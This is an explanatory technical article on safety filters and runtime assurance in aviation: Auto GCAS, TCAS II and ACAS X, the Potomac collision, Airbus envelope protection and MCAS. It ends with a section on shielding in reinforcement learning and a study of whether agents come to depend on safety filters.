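Avoiding harm comes first because pilots are almost never about to hit the ground, so a fault that takes control at the wrong time could destroy an aircraft that was in no danger. Avoiding interference comes second because pilots may switch off a system that interferes with their flying, and it then can't prevent collisions. Suppose one design prevents 98 percent of ground collisions when it is on, but is so annoying that pilots switch it off for a third of their flying. Another prevents only 90 percent, but pilots always leave it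 on. If the risk is the same throughout, the first design prevents about 65 percent of collisions overall and the second prevents 90 percent.

#### Conditions that block a recovery

The first two requirements led to a list of situations in which Auto GCAS must not act. It stays inactive during landing, when the pilot intends to touch down, and during aerial refuelling, when a sudden pull-up could make the aircraft hit the tanker. It also stays inactive when the angle of attack is too high or the speed too low, and it informs the pilot when the speed is too low for a recovery.

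LeClair and colleagues recommend a different rule for light aircraft, which would let the system act outside the autopilot's normal range of speed, bank and pitch, even if the recovery is then less likely to succeed. This makes sense when a crash is otherwise certain. The F-16's rule makes more sense if the system might be wrong about the crash, or if the pull-up might make the aircraft uncontrollable.

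#### Integrity checks and the crash in South Korea

Auto GCAS must also stay inactive when a supporting subsystem has failed. If the inertial navigation gave a false attitude, for example, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. A set of hardware and software tests called System Wide Integrity Management checks for such faults, and protection resumes when the fault clears.

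Auto GCAS depends on other equipment, so an electrical or navigation failure can disable it. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes the crash in South Korea of an F-16 with Auto GCAS that partially lost electrical power eleven seconds after takeoff. In less than 30 seconds, essential systems began to fail, including the inertial navigation and Auto GCAS itself. Investigators could not determine the cause of the power loss. Cohen (2024), in *Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea*, reports that the aircraft came down in a field. The crash provides little evidence about the collision logic, which had stopped running.

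Navigation failures can also disorient the pilot. In December 2020, an F-16 pilot in Michigan entered cloud after trouble with the GPS, lost sight of the wingman, became disoriented and flew into the ground. The U.S. Air Force (2021) estimated that the aircraft had reached 600 knots, with its nose pointing straight down at one point. Three years later, another F-16 crashed off South Korea after its combined GPS and inertial unit and its backup both failed in bad weather, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea*. That pilot ejected safely. Auto GCAS relies on the same kind of navigation data, so a similar failure may make it unavailable when a disoriented pilot needs it.

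### What the pilot controls

The pilot can interrupt a recovery or switch the whole system off. The system also has two protection levels. The "norm" level has buffers that suit most flying. The smaller buffers of the "min" level let pilots fly very low without nuisance activations, but they give less protection.

The pilot can also start a recovery manually, which could help someone who is conscious but has lost track of which way is up. Edwards Air Force Base reports that engineers tested this function alongside Auto GCAS in 2010.

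The earlier safety proofs assume that nothing can overrule the filter. The override breaks this assumption, because a disoriented pilot could cancel a correct recovery. The guarantee is strongest when the pilot is unconscious and can't use the override, as in the case over Arizona. The designers accepted the weaker guarantee because the override protects against faults in the filter and because pilots trusted a system they could turn off.

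### False alarms and missed detections

Designers can state the trade-off as two probabilities:

α = P(recovery starts | no collision is imminent)
β = P(no recovery starts | a collision is imminent)

A larger buffer reduces *missed detections* (type II errors, β) because the system can tolerate larger errors in the map or the predicted path. But it increases *false alarms* (type I errors, α) because more low passes over a ridge will trigger a recovery.

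The right balance between missed dangers and false alarms depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues compare Auto GCAS with elevator doors, which must almost never miss a person in the way but can reopen needlessly without much harm. In a fighter, a false alarm interrupts the mission and may lead the pilot to turn the system off. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots do so.

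Because real emergencies are rare, α has to be tiny. Suppose a pilot comes close to hitting the ground once in 100,000 flight hours, and the system makes an unnecessary recovery once in 1,000 hours. Pilots would experience 100 unnecessary recoveries for every useful one, even if the system detected every impending collision.

The design target for missed detections was to prevent up to 98 percent of the ground collisions in the historical record. Hobbs and colleagues call this figure the system's reliability, and AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says that the system can prevent 98 percent of deaths from such collisions. The figure is the share of past accidents that the design should cover, not a success rate measured in service, and it assumes that the equipment works and the pilot has left it on.

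### Why test pilots trusted it

Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base. The pilots' most important reason for trusting the collision avoidance system was that it avoided false alarms. They also valued its reliability, which they had experienced in tests, and the chevrons, which let them anticipate a recovery. They liked the recovery manoeuvre because it matched their training.

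The researchers also worried that pilots would trust the system too much. The chevrons show how close the aircraft is to needing a recovery, so a pilot could use them to fly closer to the ground than before. A pilot who believed that Auto GCAS would always intervene might even treat it as a combat tool. The design assumes that pilots fly as they did without the system.

These interviews help explain why pilots accepted the system, but they don't show how common that trust is. Test pilots know the system far better than most squadron pilots do, and 15 of them cannot represent the whole force. The study also didn't measure whether pilots took more risks after the system arrived.

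### Tests and service

Research on automatic recovery began in the 1980s. Shapiro reports that the final development programme, which ended in 2010, included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. Edwards Air Force Base reports more than 2,000 recoveries for the 2010 project, but the two sources may be counting different things. If the 1,670 recoveries were independent, engineers could be 95 percent confident that the failure rate was below 0.18 percent, but they were not fully independent because each flight included many recoveries by the same aircraft under similar conditions.

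Engineers also have to look for false alarms in flights where no recovery should happen, because successful recoveries don't show whether the system activates unnecessarily. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base reports that on the last test flight, the crew checked for false alarms by flying low over Death Valley and through the peaks and canyons of the Sierra Nevada.

The Air Force began installing Auto GCAS on its newer F-16s in September 2014. Before the end of that year, two F-16 pilots became disoriented and died. One crashed into the Gulf of Mexico and the other crashed during a landing approach in the Middle East. A pilot who had known both, and whom the system saved soon afterwards, wrote that it might have prevented their deaths.

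Older F-16s had to wait for the system because their flight control computers were analogue and had no software to update. AFRL designed digital cards to add to those computers. According to Air Force Safety Center figures in Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* (2022), the system was on all active F-22s, nearly all of the Air Force's F-35As and about two-thirds of F-16s. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that work to expand and upgrade the F-16 system continues.

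The F-35A began receiving the automatic ground collision avoidance system in July 2019, seven years earlier than planned, according to Lockheed Martin's *Life Saving Anti-Collision Software Integrated into First F-35s* (2019). The F-35B and F-35C were to follow. The F-35 programme office expects the system to prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the life of the fleet, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*.

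The Navy and Marine Corps started later, developing the Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System (ATAWS) for older F/A-18 Hornets. It levels the wings and pulls up if the pilot doesn't respond to warnings, but it cannot add power because these aircraft have manual throttles. *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet* (Briggs, 2026) reports 64 test flights, including 16 over desert and mountains to look for nuisance activations. The testers saw only minor anomalies, and the Navy planned to start the rollout in 2026.

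In November 2025, the Navy asked industry for a software solution for the newer Super Hornets and Growlers. Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* notes that the Navy is not simply copying the Air Force's system. In September 2026, Aviation Week reported that the Navy was about to begin installation.

### What the count of saves can show

By the time the rescued student visited Edwards in August 2016, Auto GCAS had saved four pilots. AFMC, the Air Force's materiel command, later put the total at eight pilots and seven aircraft. Wetsig, in *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, gives 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, with the most recent confirmed save in July 2020. (There are more pilots than aircraft because some F-16s have two seats.)

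In the latest dated official count, from April 2022, the Air Force Safety Center credited the system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) dates the F-22 incidents to 2016, 2020 and 2021. Popular Science describes only one of the three as completely confirmed. The Aviationist still repeated the 2022 total in November 2025.

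These cases are strong evidence that the system works in real emergencies. In the Arizona case, the head-up display recording shows an unconscious pilot, a steep dive and a recovery that began before the pilot woke. Without Auto GCAS, the aircraft would very likely have crashed.

The total number of saves is much weaker evidence of how much the system reduces the risk of a crash. Counting a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, but some pilots might have pulled up in time. The count also leaves out failures. Fifteen saves would be an excellent record if no equipped aircraft had hit the ground, but if fifteen had, the system would have caught only half of the emergencies. If pilots took more risks because they trusted the system, the number of saves would rise even though flying had become no safer.

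The Air Force initially predicted, based on historical accident rates, that Auto GCAS would save 10 lives over the remaining service life of the F-16 fleet. The system passed that number in less than six years. The forecast may have been too low, some of the saves may not have been certain crashes, or pilots may have flown differently. The number of saves alone is not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

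A useful comparison would be the number of ground collisions per flight hour in aircraft with and without the system, for similar kinds of flying. Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, made a similar point in 2003 when he reviewed the accident study that had helped to halt the programme. He told Shapiro that the study had no denominators and was unusable. When he added flying hours, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly to avoid the ground or were incapacitated. This finding helped to revive Auto GCAS.

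Some evidence suggests that the rate fell. LeClair and colleagues state that automatic systems significantly reduced ground collisions in military fighters where warnings had not done enough. Kevin Price, a fighter specialist at AFRL, told Wetsig that Auto GCAS had "essentially solved" the problem for the newer Air Force F-16s. Both sources know the programme well, but LeClair's team included developers of the system and AFRL helped to create it.

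### Avoiding other aircraft

Midair collisions account for about 24 percent of F-16 losses, and most happen in training. The Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System (Auto ACAS) is designed to prevent them. Like the ground system, it intervenes only at the last moment, but it requires the aircraft to cooperate. Each aircraft continuously calculates its possible escape manoeuvres and exchanges them with the other over a data link, so that the two systems can select compatible ones.

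Pulling up can steer an aircraft into the one it is trying to avoid, so Auto ACAS chooses from nine manoeuvres. One pushes the nose down, one locks the controls until the danger has passed, and seven combine a roll with a pull. The test version used a pod that F-16s often carry to record training flights. Auto ACAS does not coordinate manoeuvres with aircraft outside its network, such as the civilian Cessna that collided with an F-16 on a training flight, killing both people in the Cessna.

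AFRL successfully flight-tested the combined ground and air system, Auto ICAS, in 2017. In July 2021, Burns told Wetsig that the system was ready for the fleet except that it lacked a data link with enough speed and encryption for operational use. The link used in the tests was unsuitable for technical and logistical reasons. AFRL was also developing a version for the F-35 with the United Kingdom and planned flight tests for summer 2022, but Price expected that aircraft to have the same problem. The US defence department projected that Auto ICAS would save 18 aircraft and eight pilots across the two fleets by 2040.

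Nobody appears to have announced a suitable data link since then. The 2026 Air Force and Navy updates cover only ground collisions, so Auto ICAS probably remains tested but not yet in service.

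## Midair collision avoidance and flight envelope protection in airliners

Airliners have carried midair collision avoidance equipment for more than thirty years, but the pilots fly the avoidance maneuver themselves. In 1986, a DC-9 and a small private aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, killing 82 people. Less than three years later, the FAA required large airliners to carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), as the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recounts in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). Many airliners also have flight envelope protection, which automatically blocks commands that would stall or overstress the aircraft.

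### How TCAS II measures danger

TCAS II, the version on most large airliners, queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and works out their range, altitude and approximate bearing from the replies. The bearing is too imprecise to show where the other aircraft is heading, so TCAS II measures danger mainly in time. If the range is r and the aircraft are closing at a speed c, the time to closest approach is roughly

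τ = r/c

Two jets closing at 900 knots are 35 seconds apart at 8.75 nautical miles. The formula works badly for aircraft on nearly parallel courses. At a range of 0.3 nautical miles and a closing speed of 20 knots, τ is 54 seconds, although a slight turn could bring the aircraft together much sooner. TCAS II therefore also has a minimum range. It tests altitude in the same way, and alerts only if the other aircraft fails both the horizontal and the vertical test. Training slides from the FAA give the thresholds, which depend on altitude:

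| | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal: time, or range | 20 to 48 s, or 0.3 to 1.3 nautical miles | 15 to 35 s, or 0.2 to 1.1 nautical miles |
| Vertical: time, or height difference | 20 to 48 s, or 850 to 1,200 ft | 15 to 35 s, or 600 to 800 ft |

A *traffic advisory* announces "Traffic, traffic" and shows a symbol on a display to help the crew look for the other aircraft. A *resolution advisory* is an instruction to climb, descend or limit the vertical speed. To choose one, TCAS II predicts the separation at closest approach after a standard climb and after a standard descent. It normally picks the direction that gives more separation, and then the mildest instruction that gives enough. If both aircraft have TCAS II, the two units coordinate to choose opposite directions.

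TCAS II has no information about the pilots' intentions, which causes nuisance alerts. Suppose an airliner is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute and will level off 1,000 feet below another. When it is 1,750 feet below, it would reach the other aircraft's altitude in 35 seconds at that rate, so TCAS II may issue a resolution advisory even though both crews are flying correctly.

### The pilot as the last component

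TCAS II has a monitor and a recovery manoeuvre, but a pilot has to fly the manoeuvre. Crews must not manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone and must obey a resolution advisory immediately, according to NTSB slides (2026). Some airlines tell their pilots to obey even if an air traffic controller has instructed otherwise. According to FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that does not respond takes over responsibility for keeping the aircraft apart.

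An advisory can fail because of its wording. According to *TCAS II version 7.1*, European monitoring found many cases in which pilots heard "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" and increased their vertical speed when they should have reduced it. The FAA says version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off". Version 7.1 also improved the logic for reversing an advisory when one aircraft follows the other up or down.

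### ACAS X and its table of costs

Engineers wrote the TCAS II logic by hand over many years. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010), a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, says the logic contains rules whose justification has been lost. This makes it hard to revise when air traffic procedures or sensors change.

The successor, ACAS X, replaces most of these rules with a table that a computer calculates beforehand. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes the approach. It starts from an *encounter model*, which gives the probability of each possible next state. The state includes the height difference, both vertical speeds, the time until the aircraft are close horizontally, and the advisory in force. The model accounts for the chance that the other aircraft climbs or descends unexpectedly,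 or that the pilot responds late.

The designers then assign penalties, the largest for a *near midair collision*, which Lincoln Laboratory defines as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The laboratory estimates that an actual collision is about a tenth as likely as a near midair collision. Smaller penalties for alerting, strengthening an advisory and reversing it discourage unnecessary interventions.

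*Dynamic programming* finds the advisory with the lowest expected total cost by working backwards from the closest approach. With k steps remaining, the cost of a state x is

J_k(x) = min over a of { c(x, a) + Σ P(x′ | x, a) J_{k−1}(x′) }

where a is an advisory or silence, c is its immediate cost, and the sum runs over the possible next states x′. At the closest approach, J₀ is the cost of a near midair collision if the aircraft are within 100 feet vertically, and zero otherwise.

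An example with invented numbers shows why waiting may be the best choice. Suppose a near midair collision carries a penalty of 1 and an alert carries a penalty of 0.01. An immediate alert leaves a 0.4 percent risk of collision, so its expected penalty is 0.014. If the system waits a second, there is a 60 percent chance that the other aircraft levels off and no alert is necessary. If it doesn't level off, the system alerts then, and the risk is 0.6 percent. The expected penalty of waiting is 0.4 × (0.01 + 0.006) = 0.0064, so the system waits. A few seconds later, the risk might be 1 percent with an immediate alert. The other aircraft still has a 60 percent chance of leveling off, but if it doesn't, a delayed alert leaves a 5 percent risk. The expected penalty is now 0.02 for alerting and 0.4 × (0.01 + 0.05) = 0.024 for waiting, so the system alerts.

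The table grows exponentially with the number of state variables, like the grids in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. In *Partially-Controlled Markov Decision Processes for Collision Avoidance Systems*, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos shrink the table by separating the variables that an advisory can affect from those it cannot. A climb changes the vertical motion but hardly affects when the aircraft will be close horizontally, so the computer can calculate that timing separately and use it to weight the costs in the vertical table.

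In flight, ACAS X looks up the cost of each advisory in a precomputed table. Because the sensors are noisy, it assigns probabilities to several possible states, interpolates between the nearest table entries for each state, and averages each advisory's cost across the states, weighted by probability. It then selects the advisory with the lowest average cost.

The result also depends on how the pilot is assumed to respond. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer note in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that earlier versions assumed a pilot who always responds the same way, and that safety can suffer when a real pilot does not. They therefore included a range of responses in the optimisation.

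FAA studies cited by the NTSB found that ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, improved safety by 20 percent and issued 65 percent fewer alerts in simulations of recorded encounters. The standard was complete in 2018, but no airline was using the system as of January 2026. European regulators did not accept it until 2025, and no rule requires airlines to switch.

### What the ACAS X proofs cover

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability assumes the worst disturbance, whereas the ACAS X table averages over likely ones. Averaging avoids many needless alerts but does not guarantee safety in a particular encounter. In work first published in 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues determined the states in which an advisory is certain to prevent a near midair collision.

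Their basic model assumes that the aircraft close at a constant horizontal speed c and that the pilot complies with at least a minimum vertical acceleration. For a climb advisory, the safe region contains the states in which

|r − ct| > 500 or z(t) > 100, for every t ≥ 0

Here r is the current horizontal distance between the aircraft in feet, and z(t) is the height above the other aircraft if the pilot complies as slowly as the model allows. Suppose both aircraft are level at the same altitude and closing at 800 feet per second. The advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, and the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of g. Gaining 100 feet takes about 5.6 seconds, so the advisory is safe only if the aircraft are more than about 4,900 feet apart when it is issued. If the pilot takes five seconds to react, this minimum distance rises to about 8,900 feet.

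*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates the theorem that the aircraft never collide if an encounter starts in the safe region and the system changes its advisory only to another safe one, however often the cycle repeats. The proof covers every combination of speeds and distances in the model. The condition above is hard to check because it covers infinitely many points in time, so the researchers also derived an explicit version without the time variable. Further models include a delay in the pilot's reaction.

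Comparing the safe regions with the advisories of a development version of ACAS X revealed counterexamples, in which a pilot could follow the advisory as modelled and still have a near midair collision. Not all of these are design errors, because the basic model requires one advisory to be sufficient for the whole encounter, while ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advice a few seconds later. The analysis therefore also includes a weaker test of whether a later advisory could still prevent the near collision. An advisory that fails this test is a more serious concern.

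The theorem verifies the safe regions and gives developers a way to check the table, but it does not verify all of ACAS X. It also relies on restrictive assumptions about the other aircraft, which *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) relaxes by treating the encounter as a game in which the other pilot makes independent decisions.

### The collision at Washington

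On 29 January 2025, a regional jet approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with a US Army helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The jet's TCAS II had announced "Traffic, traffic" 19 seconds before the collision, but it issued no resolution advisory because the system suppresses these advisories below 900 feet above the ground during descent.

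The airline trained its pilots not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. The NTSB considers it unlikely that the crew made a focused search for the helicopter, because they were busy with the landing and the announcement did not indicate where to look. The crew saw the helicopter about one second before impact. The helicopter had no collision avoidance system, and its crew never noticed the danger.

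The altitude limit dates from a time when aircraft waiting on the ground could trigger resolution advisories in landing aircraft. Modern transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which can reduce these false alarms, but the limit has not changed. The F-16's automatic system also stays inactive during landing, but it prevents collisions with the ground, which a landing pilot intends to reach. That reason for staying inactive does not apply to a system that prevents collisions between aircraft.

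Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter with different equipment, at least 100 times for each version. The table gives the reduction in the risk of a near midair collision:

| Equipment | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|
| TCAS II with resolution advisories down to 300 ft | More than 65% |
| ACAS Xa with resolution advisories down to 300 ft | More than 90% |
| ACAS Xr, the helicopter version, with the jet's TCAS II limits unchanged | More than 50% |

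With its current limits, ACAS Xa would have given a traffic advisory about eight seconds earlier but no resolution advisory, so the altitude limit mattered more in this encounter than the newer logic.

The simulated pilots obeyed every initial resolution advisory after five seconds, which real pilots may not do. The simulations also covered only one encounter, so they cannot show how many needless climbs landing aircraft would make under a lower limit. Even with the present limit, there were about 15 resolution advisories a month within ten nautical miles of the airport. The NTSB therefore recommended that the FAA first study lower limits for ACAS Xa and require them only if they prove safe.

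It also recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on new and existing airliners that must now carry TCAS, and ACAS Xr on helicopters in the busiest airspace once its standard is ready. Traffic advisories should announce the other aircraft's direction, distance and relative altitude. In a simulation, a system that used the position broadcasts of other aircraft would have given the jet's crew such an alert 59 seconds before the collision.

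Better alerts would not have removed the main hazard. In its probable cause, the NTSB first cites the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway approach, and it also cites the reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other. It lists the limits of the alerting systems as a contributing factor.

### Flight envelope protection

In a *fly-by-wire* airliner, computers translate the pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces. They can therefore modify a command before it takes effect, as a safety filter does. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) describes the Airbus A330's system in *In-flight upset* (2011). In *normal law*, its fully protected mode, the computers limit several quantities:

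| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Angle of attack | A maximum that depends on flight conditions and protects against a stall |
| Bank | 67°, returning to 33° if the pilot releases the stick |
| Load factor | −1 to 2.5 g, or 0 to 2 g with the flaps extended |

The *angle of attack* is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The bank and load factor limits are consistent, because a level turn at 67 degrees of bank needs about 2.5 g. The A330 also has protection against excessive speed and pitch.

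Airbus pilots cannot exceed these limits in normal law, even by moving the stick all the way. The Boeing 777 has soft limits. Its controls become harder to move as the aircraft approaches a limit, but a pilot can exceed it by using more force. Airbus's hard limits let a pilot pull fully back in an emergency without having to judge where the stall is, while Boeing's soft limits let the pilot override the computer if it is wrong.

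Envelope protection depends on reliable inputs. After certain failures, the A330 changes to *alternate law*, which lacks angle of attack protection and uses different logic for some other limits. An angle of attack input outside −10 to 30 degrees also causes this change. Further failures lead to *direct law,* in which the control surfaces follow the stick and there is no envelope protection.

Pilots can therefore lose the protection when they most need it. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes of Air France Flight 447, an A330 over the Atlantic. The aircraft changed to alternate law, the crew pulled it into a stall that normal law is designed to prevent, and all 228 people on board died.

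### Qantas Flight 72

Envelope protection can also act when the aircraft is in no danger. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when the flight computers suddenly pushed the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

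The A330 had three angle of attack sensors, each connected to its own data unit. For most measurements, the flight computers used the median of the three values, which a single bad value cannot move far. For the angle of attack, they used the average of sensors 1 and 2. Sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the nose, so both could be wrong in the same way if the aircraft flew slightly sideways. The median would then have been one of their values instead of the correct value from sensor 1 on the left.

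Airbus added checks to keep a faulty value out of the average:

- If sensor 1 or 2 differed too much from the median, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
- If a sensor's value stayed wrong for more than one second, the computers rejected its data unit for the rest of the flight.
- After the 1.2 seconds, the computers accepted the next average without comparing it with the median.

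These rules handled a single spike and a permanent fault, but one data unit sent repeated short spikes, and one was present when the 1.2 seconds ended. The computers averaged the false reading of 50.6 degrees with the correct one of about 2.3. The result was about 26 degrees, far too high for safe flight, while the median would have stayed near 2.3.

In response to the false value, the stall protection moved the elevators by 4 degrees, and a function that counteracts a nose-up tendency at high speed added another 6. The captain pulled back on the stick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It lost about 150 feet in that time and 690 feet in all before climbing back to its previous altitude.

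The backup computers did not prevent a repeat. Each computer has two channels that check each other. In the computer controlling the elevators, the channels sampled the spikes at slightly different times and disagreed, so a second computer took over. It used the same algorithm and pitched the nose down again less than three minutes after the first upset. Different teams had written the software for the two channels from the same specification, which guards against programming mistakes but not against a mistake in the specification.

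The ATSB found that this was the only such event in over 28 million flight hours and that its frequency was acceptable under the certification rules for a "hazardous" failure, which allow roughly one in ten million flight hours. But one event is weak evidence for such a low rate, because a true rate of up to about 1.7 in ten million is also consistent with it at 95 percent confidence.

The design did limit the harm near the ground. Below 500 feet, the stall protection waited two seconds before acting, long enough for the computers to reject a persistently wrong value. The other function worked only at high speed. According to the ATSB (2011), Airbus has since redesigned the algorithm so that bad data from any one unit cannot affect it.

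### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) so that the 737 MAX would handle like earlier 737s at a high angle of attack. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It was not a safety filter, because nobody had defined a safe set for it or proved that it kept the aircraft inside one. But it could override the pilots on the basis of a sensor reading, so its failures are relevant to filters that do the same.

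On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, found that a faulty sensor had indicated a high angle of attack and that the flight control software MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down. Five months later, a similar malfunction brought down an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX and killed 157 people, according to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*. Regulators then grounded the 737 MAX fleet.

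Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) quotes KNKT's list of contributing factors, which includes the decision to let MCAS rely on a single angle of attack sensor. Comparing two sensors can reveal a fault but not which sensor is wrong, so the software has to switch the function off. That is acceptable for a handling aid, but stall protection has to keep working after one failure, so it needs at least three sensors or another way to identify the faulty one. Flight 72 shows that the logic for combining the sensors' readings needs as much scrutiny as the sensors.

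MCAS also had too much authority. Each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, but MCAS could activate again after the pilots had corrected the trim, so the total movement was not limited. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. The crews of the fatal flight and the flight before it each took about eight. Boeing had also reasoned that pulling on the control column would be enough to counter MCAS. In a later simulator test, described in South China Morning Post's *Indonesia's Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX*, the column became too heavy to move after two activations without correction.

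The pilots did have an override, a pair of switches that cut off the stabiliser's electric motor, but it was of little use to a crew that did not recognise the malfunction. The crew on the previous flight used the switches and landed safely. The crew of Flight 610 did not use them, and investigators found that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly to such a malfunction (Euronews, 2019).

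Boeing (2019) changed MCAS so that it acts only if both angle of attack sensors agree, it activates only once for each high angle of attack event, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. Boeing also revised the manuals and training.

A crew that knows about the override may still be unable to regain control. The Ethiopian crew used the cut-out switches, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air. Designers therefore have to check that an override still works in the states a faulty intervention can produce.

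## Machine learning in the controller and in the filter

Neural networks play two roles in runtime assurance. As the primary controller, a network is the kind of unverified component that a filter is supposed to keep within safe limits. As part of the filter, it can handle systems with too many state variables for grid-based methods and hazards that nobody can write as an inequality, but safety then depends on the network.

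### A learned controller behind a conventional filter

A conventional filter needs no changes to work with a neural network controller, because its check uses only the state and the desired command. However, a neural network sometimes supplies the state too.

TaxiNet is a network that helps an aircraft follow the centre line of a taxiway. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes its 24 layers, which turn a camera picture into two numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to the line. A separate controller uses these numbers to steer. A filter that keeps the aircraft within e_max metres of the line would enforce

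h = e_max − |e| ≥ 0

where e is the distance that TaxiNet estimates. If the network puts the aircraft on the line when it is really 5 metres to the left, a filter using the same estimate calculates a full margin. The filter therefore needs an independent measurement of position or a reliable limit on the network's error.

Cofer and colleagues studied runtime assurance for learned taxiing in 2020 and flight-tested a collision avoidance network with runtime assurance in 2022, according to the references in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

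Test aircraft have additional safeguards. The X-62A can carry an AI pilot, although a human flew the Guardrails tests. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* presents a design in which a neural network flies a specialised test aircraft as a wingman into formation with a piloted leader. Besides the collision and geofence filter, the design includes the flight-limit monitor and the safety pilot described earlier.

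These layers protect people but make the filter harder to evaluate. If the safety pilot takes over early, the test does not show whether the filter would have worked.

### Shielding in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its *policy*, its rule for choosing actions, to earn more reward. An agent that learned to drive this way would crash many times, but a shield can prevent the crashes.

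*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) described two places to put a shield. A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action if it is unsafe.

A computer finds the safe actions by solving a game between the controller and its environment. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) calls a state safe if the controller has a strategy that avoids violations forever, whatever the environment does. In a system with finitely many states, these safe states form the viability kernel, and the shield permits the actions that are certain to keep the system inside it.

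Shields have since become easier to build. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates the model automatically for simple grid worlds and computes the shield once, before training. In one world, the agent crosses slippery ground beside lava. It may slip whatever it does, so the tool calculates the lowest achievable probability of ever touching the lava. In another, an adversary chases the agent. The shield assumes the adversary will make the moves that are worst for the agent, so the agent can learn its task without also having to learn evasion by trial and error.

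A shield can protect the machine while the agent explores during training, protect against mistakes in the finished policy, or do both. But shielding during training changes what the agent learns. Suppose the agent commands full acceleration near a wall and the shield brakes instead. The car stops safely and the agent receives its reward. If the training data pair that reward with the command to accelerate, the agent learns that accelerating towards walls is acceptable.

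### Do agents come to depend on the filter?

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tested this by training 880 agents with and without filters. The team included Kerianne Hobbs of the Air Force Research Laboratory, lead author of the tutorial cited throughout. The agents had to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The docking filter enforced a speed limit that fell with the distance d to the target:

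h = 0.2 + 0.00205d − v ≥ 0

With d in metres and the speed v in metres per second, this allows about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres. The filter also capped the speed along each axis at 10 metres per second.

The researchers trained ten agents from different random seeds for each set-up, then tested each agent 100 times with the filter and 100 times without it. The table gives the results for two-dimensional docking with a switching filter, a safe set computed beforehand, and the PPO learning algorithm. The last column gives averages per attempt.

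| Training | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Steps with a violation, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 60% | 47% | 132 of 261 |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1 of 759 |
| Filter, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 155 of 230 |
| Filter, penalty for each intervention | 88% | 89% | 1 of 703 |
| Filter, with its commands recorded as the agent's own | 0% | 0% | 18 of 18 |

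Agents trained behind the filter, with no penalty when it intervened, docked almost as often after the researchers removed the filter, but they broke a safety limit in two-thirds of their steps. Training with a small penalty for each intervention almost eliminated these violations.

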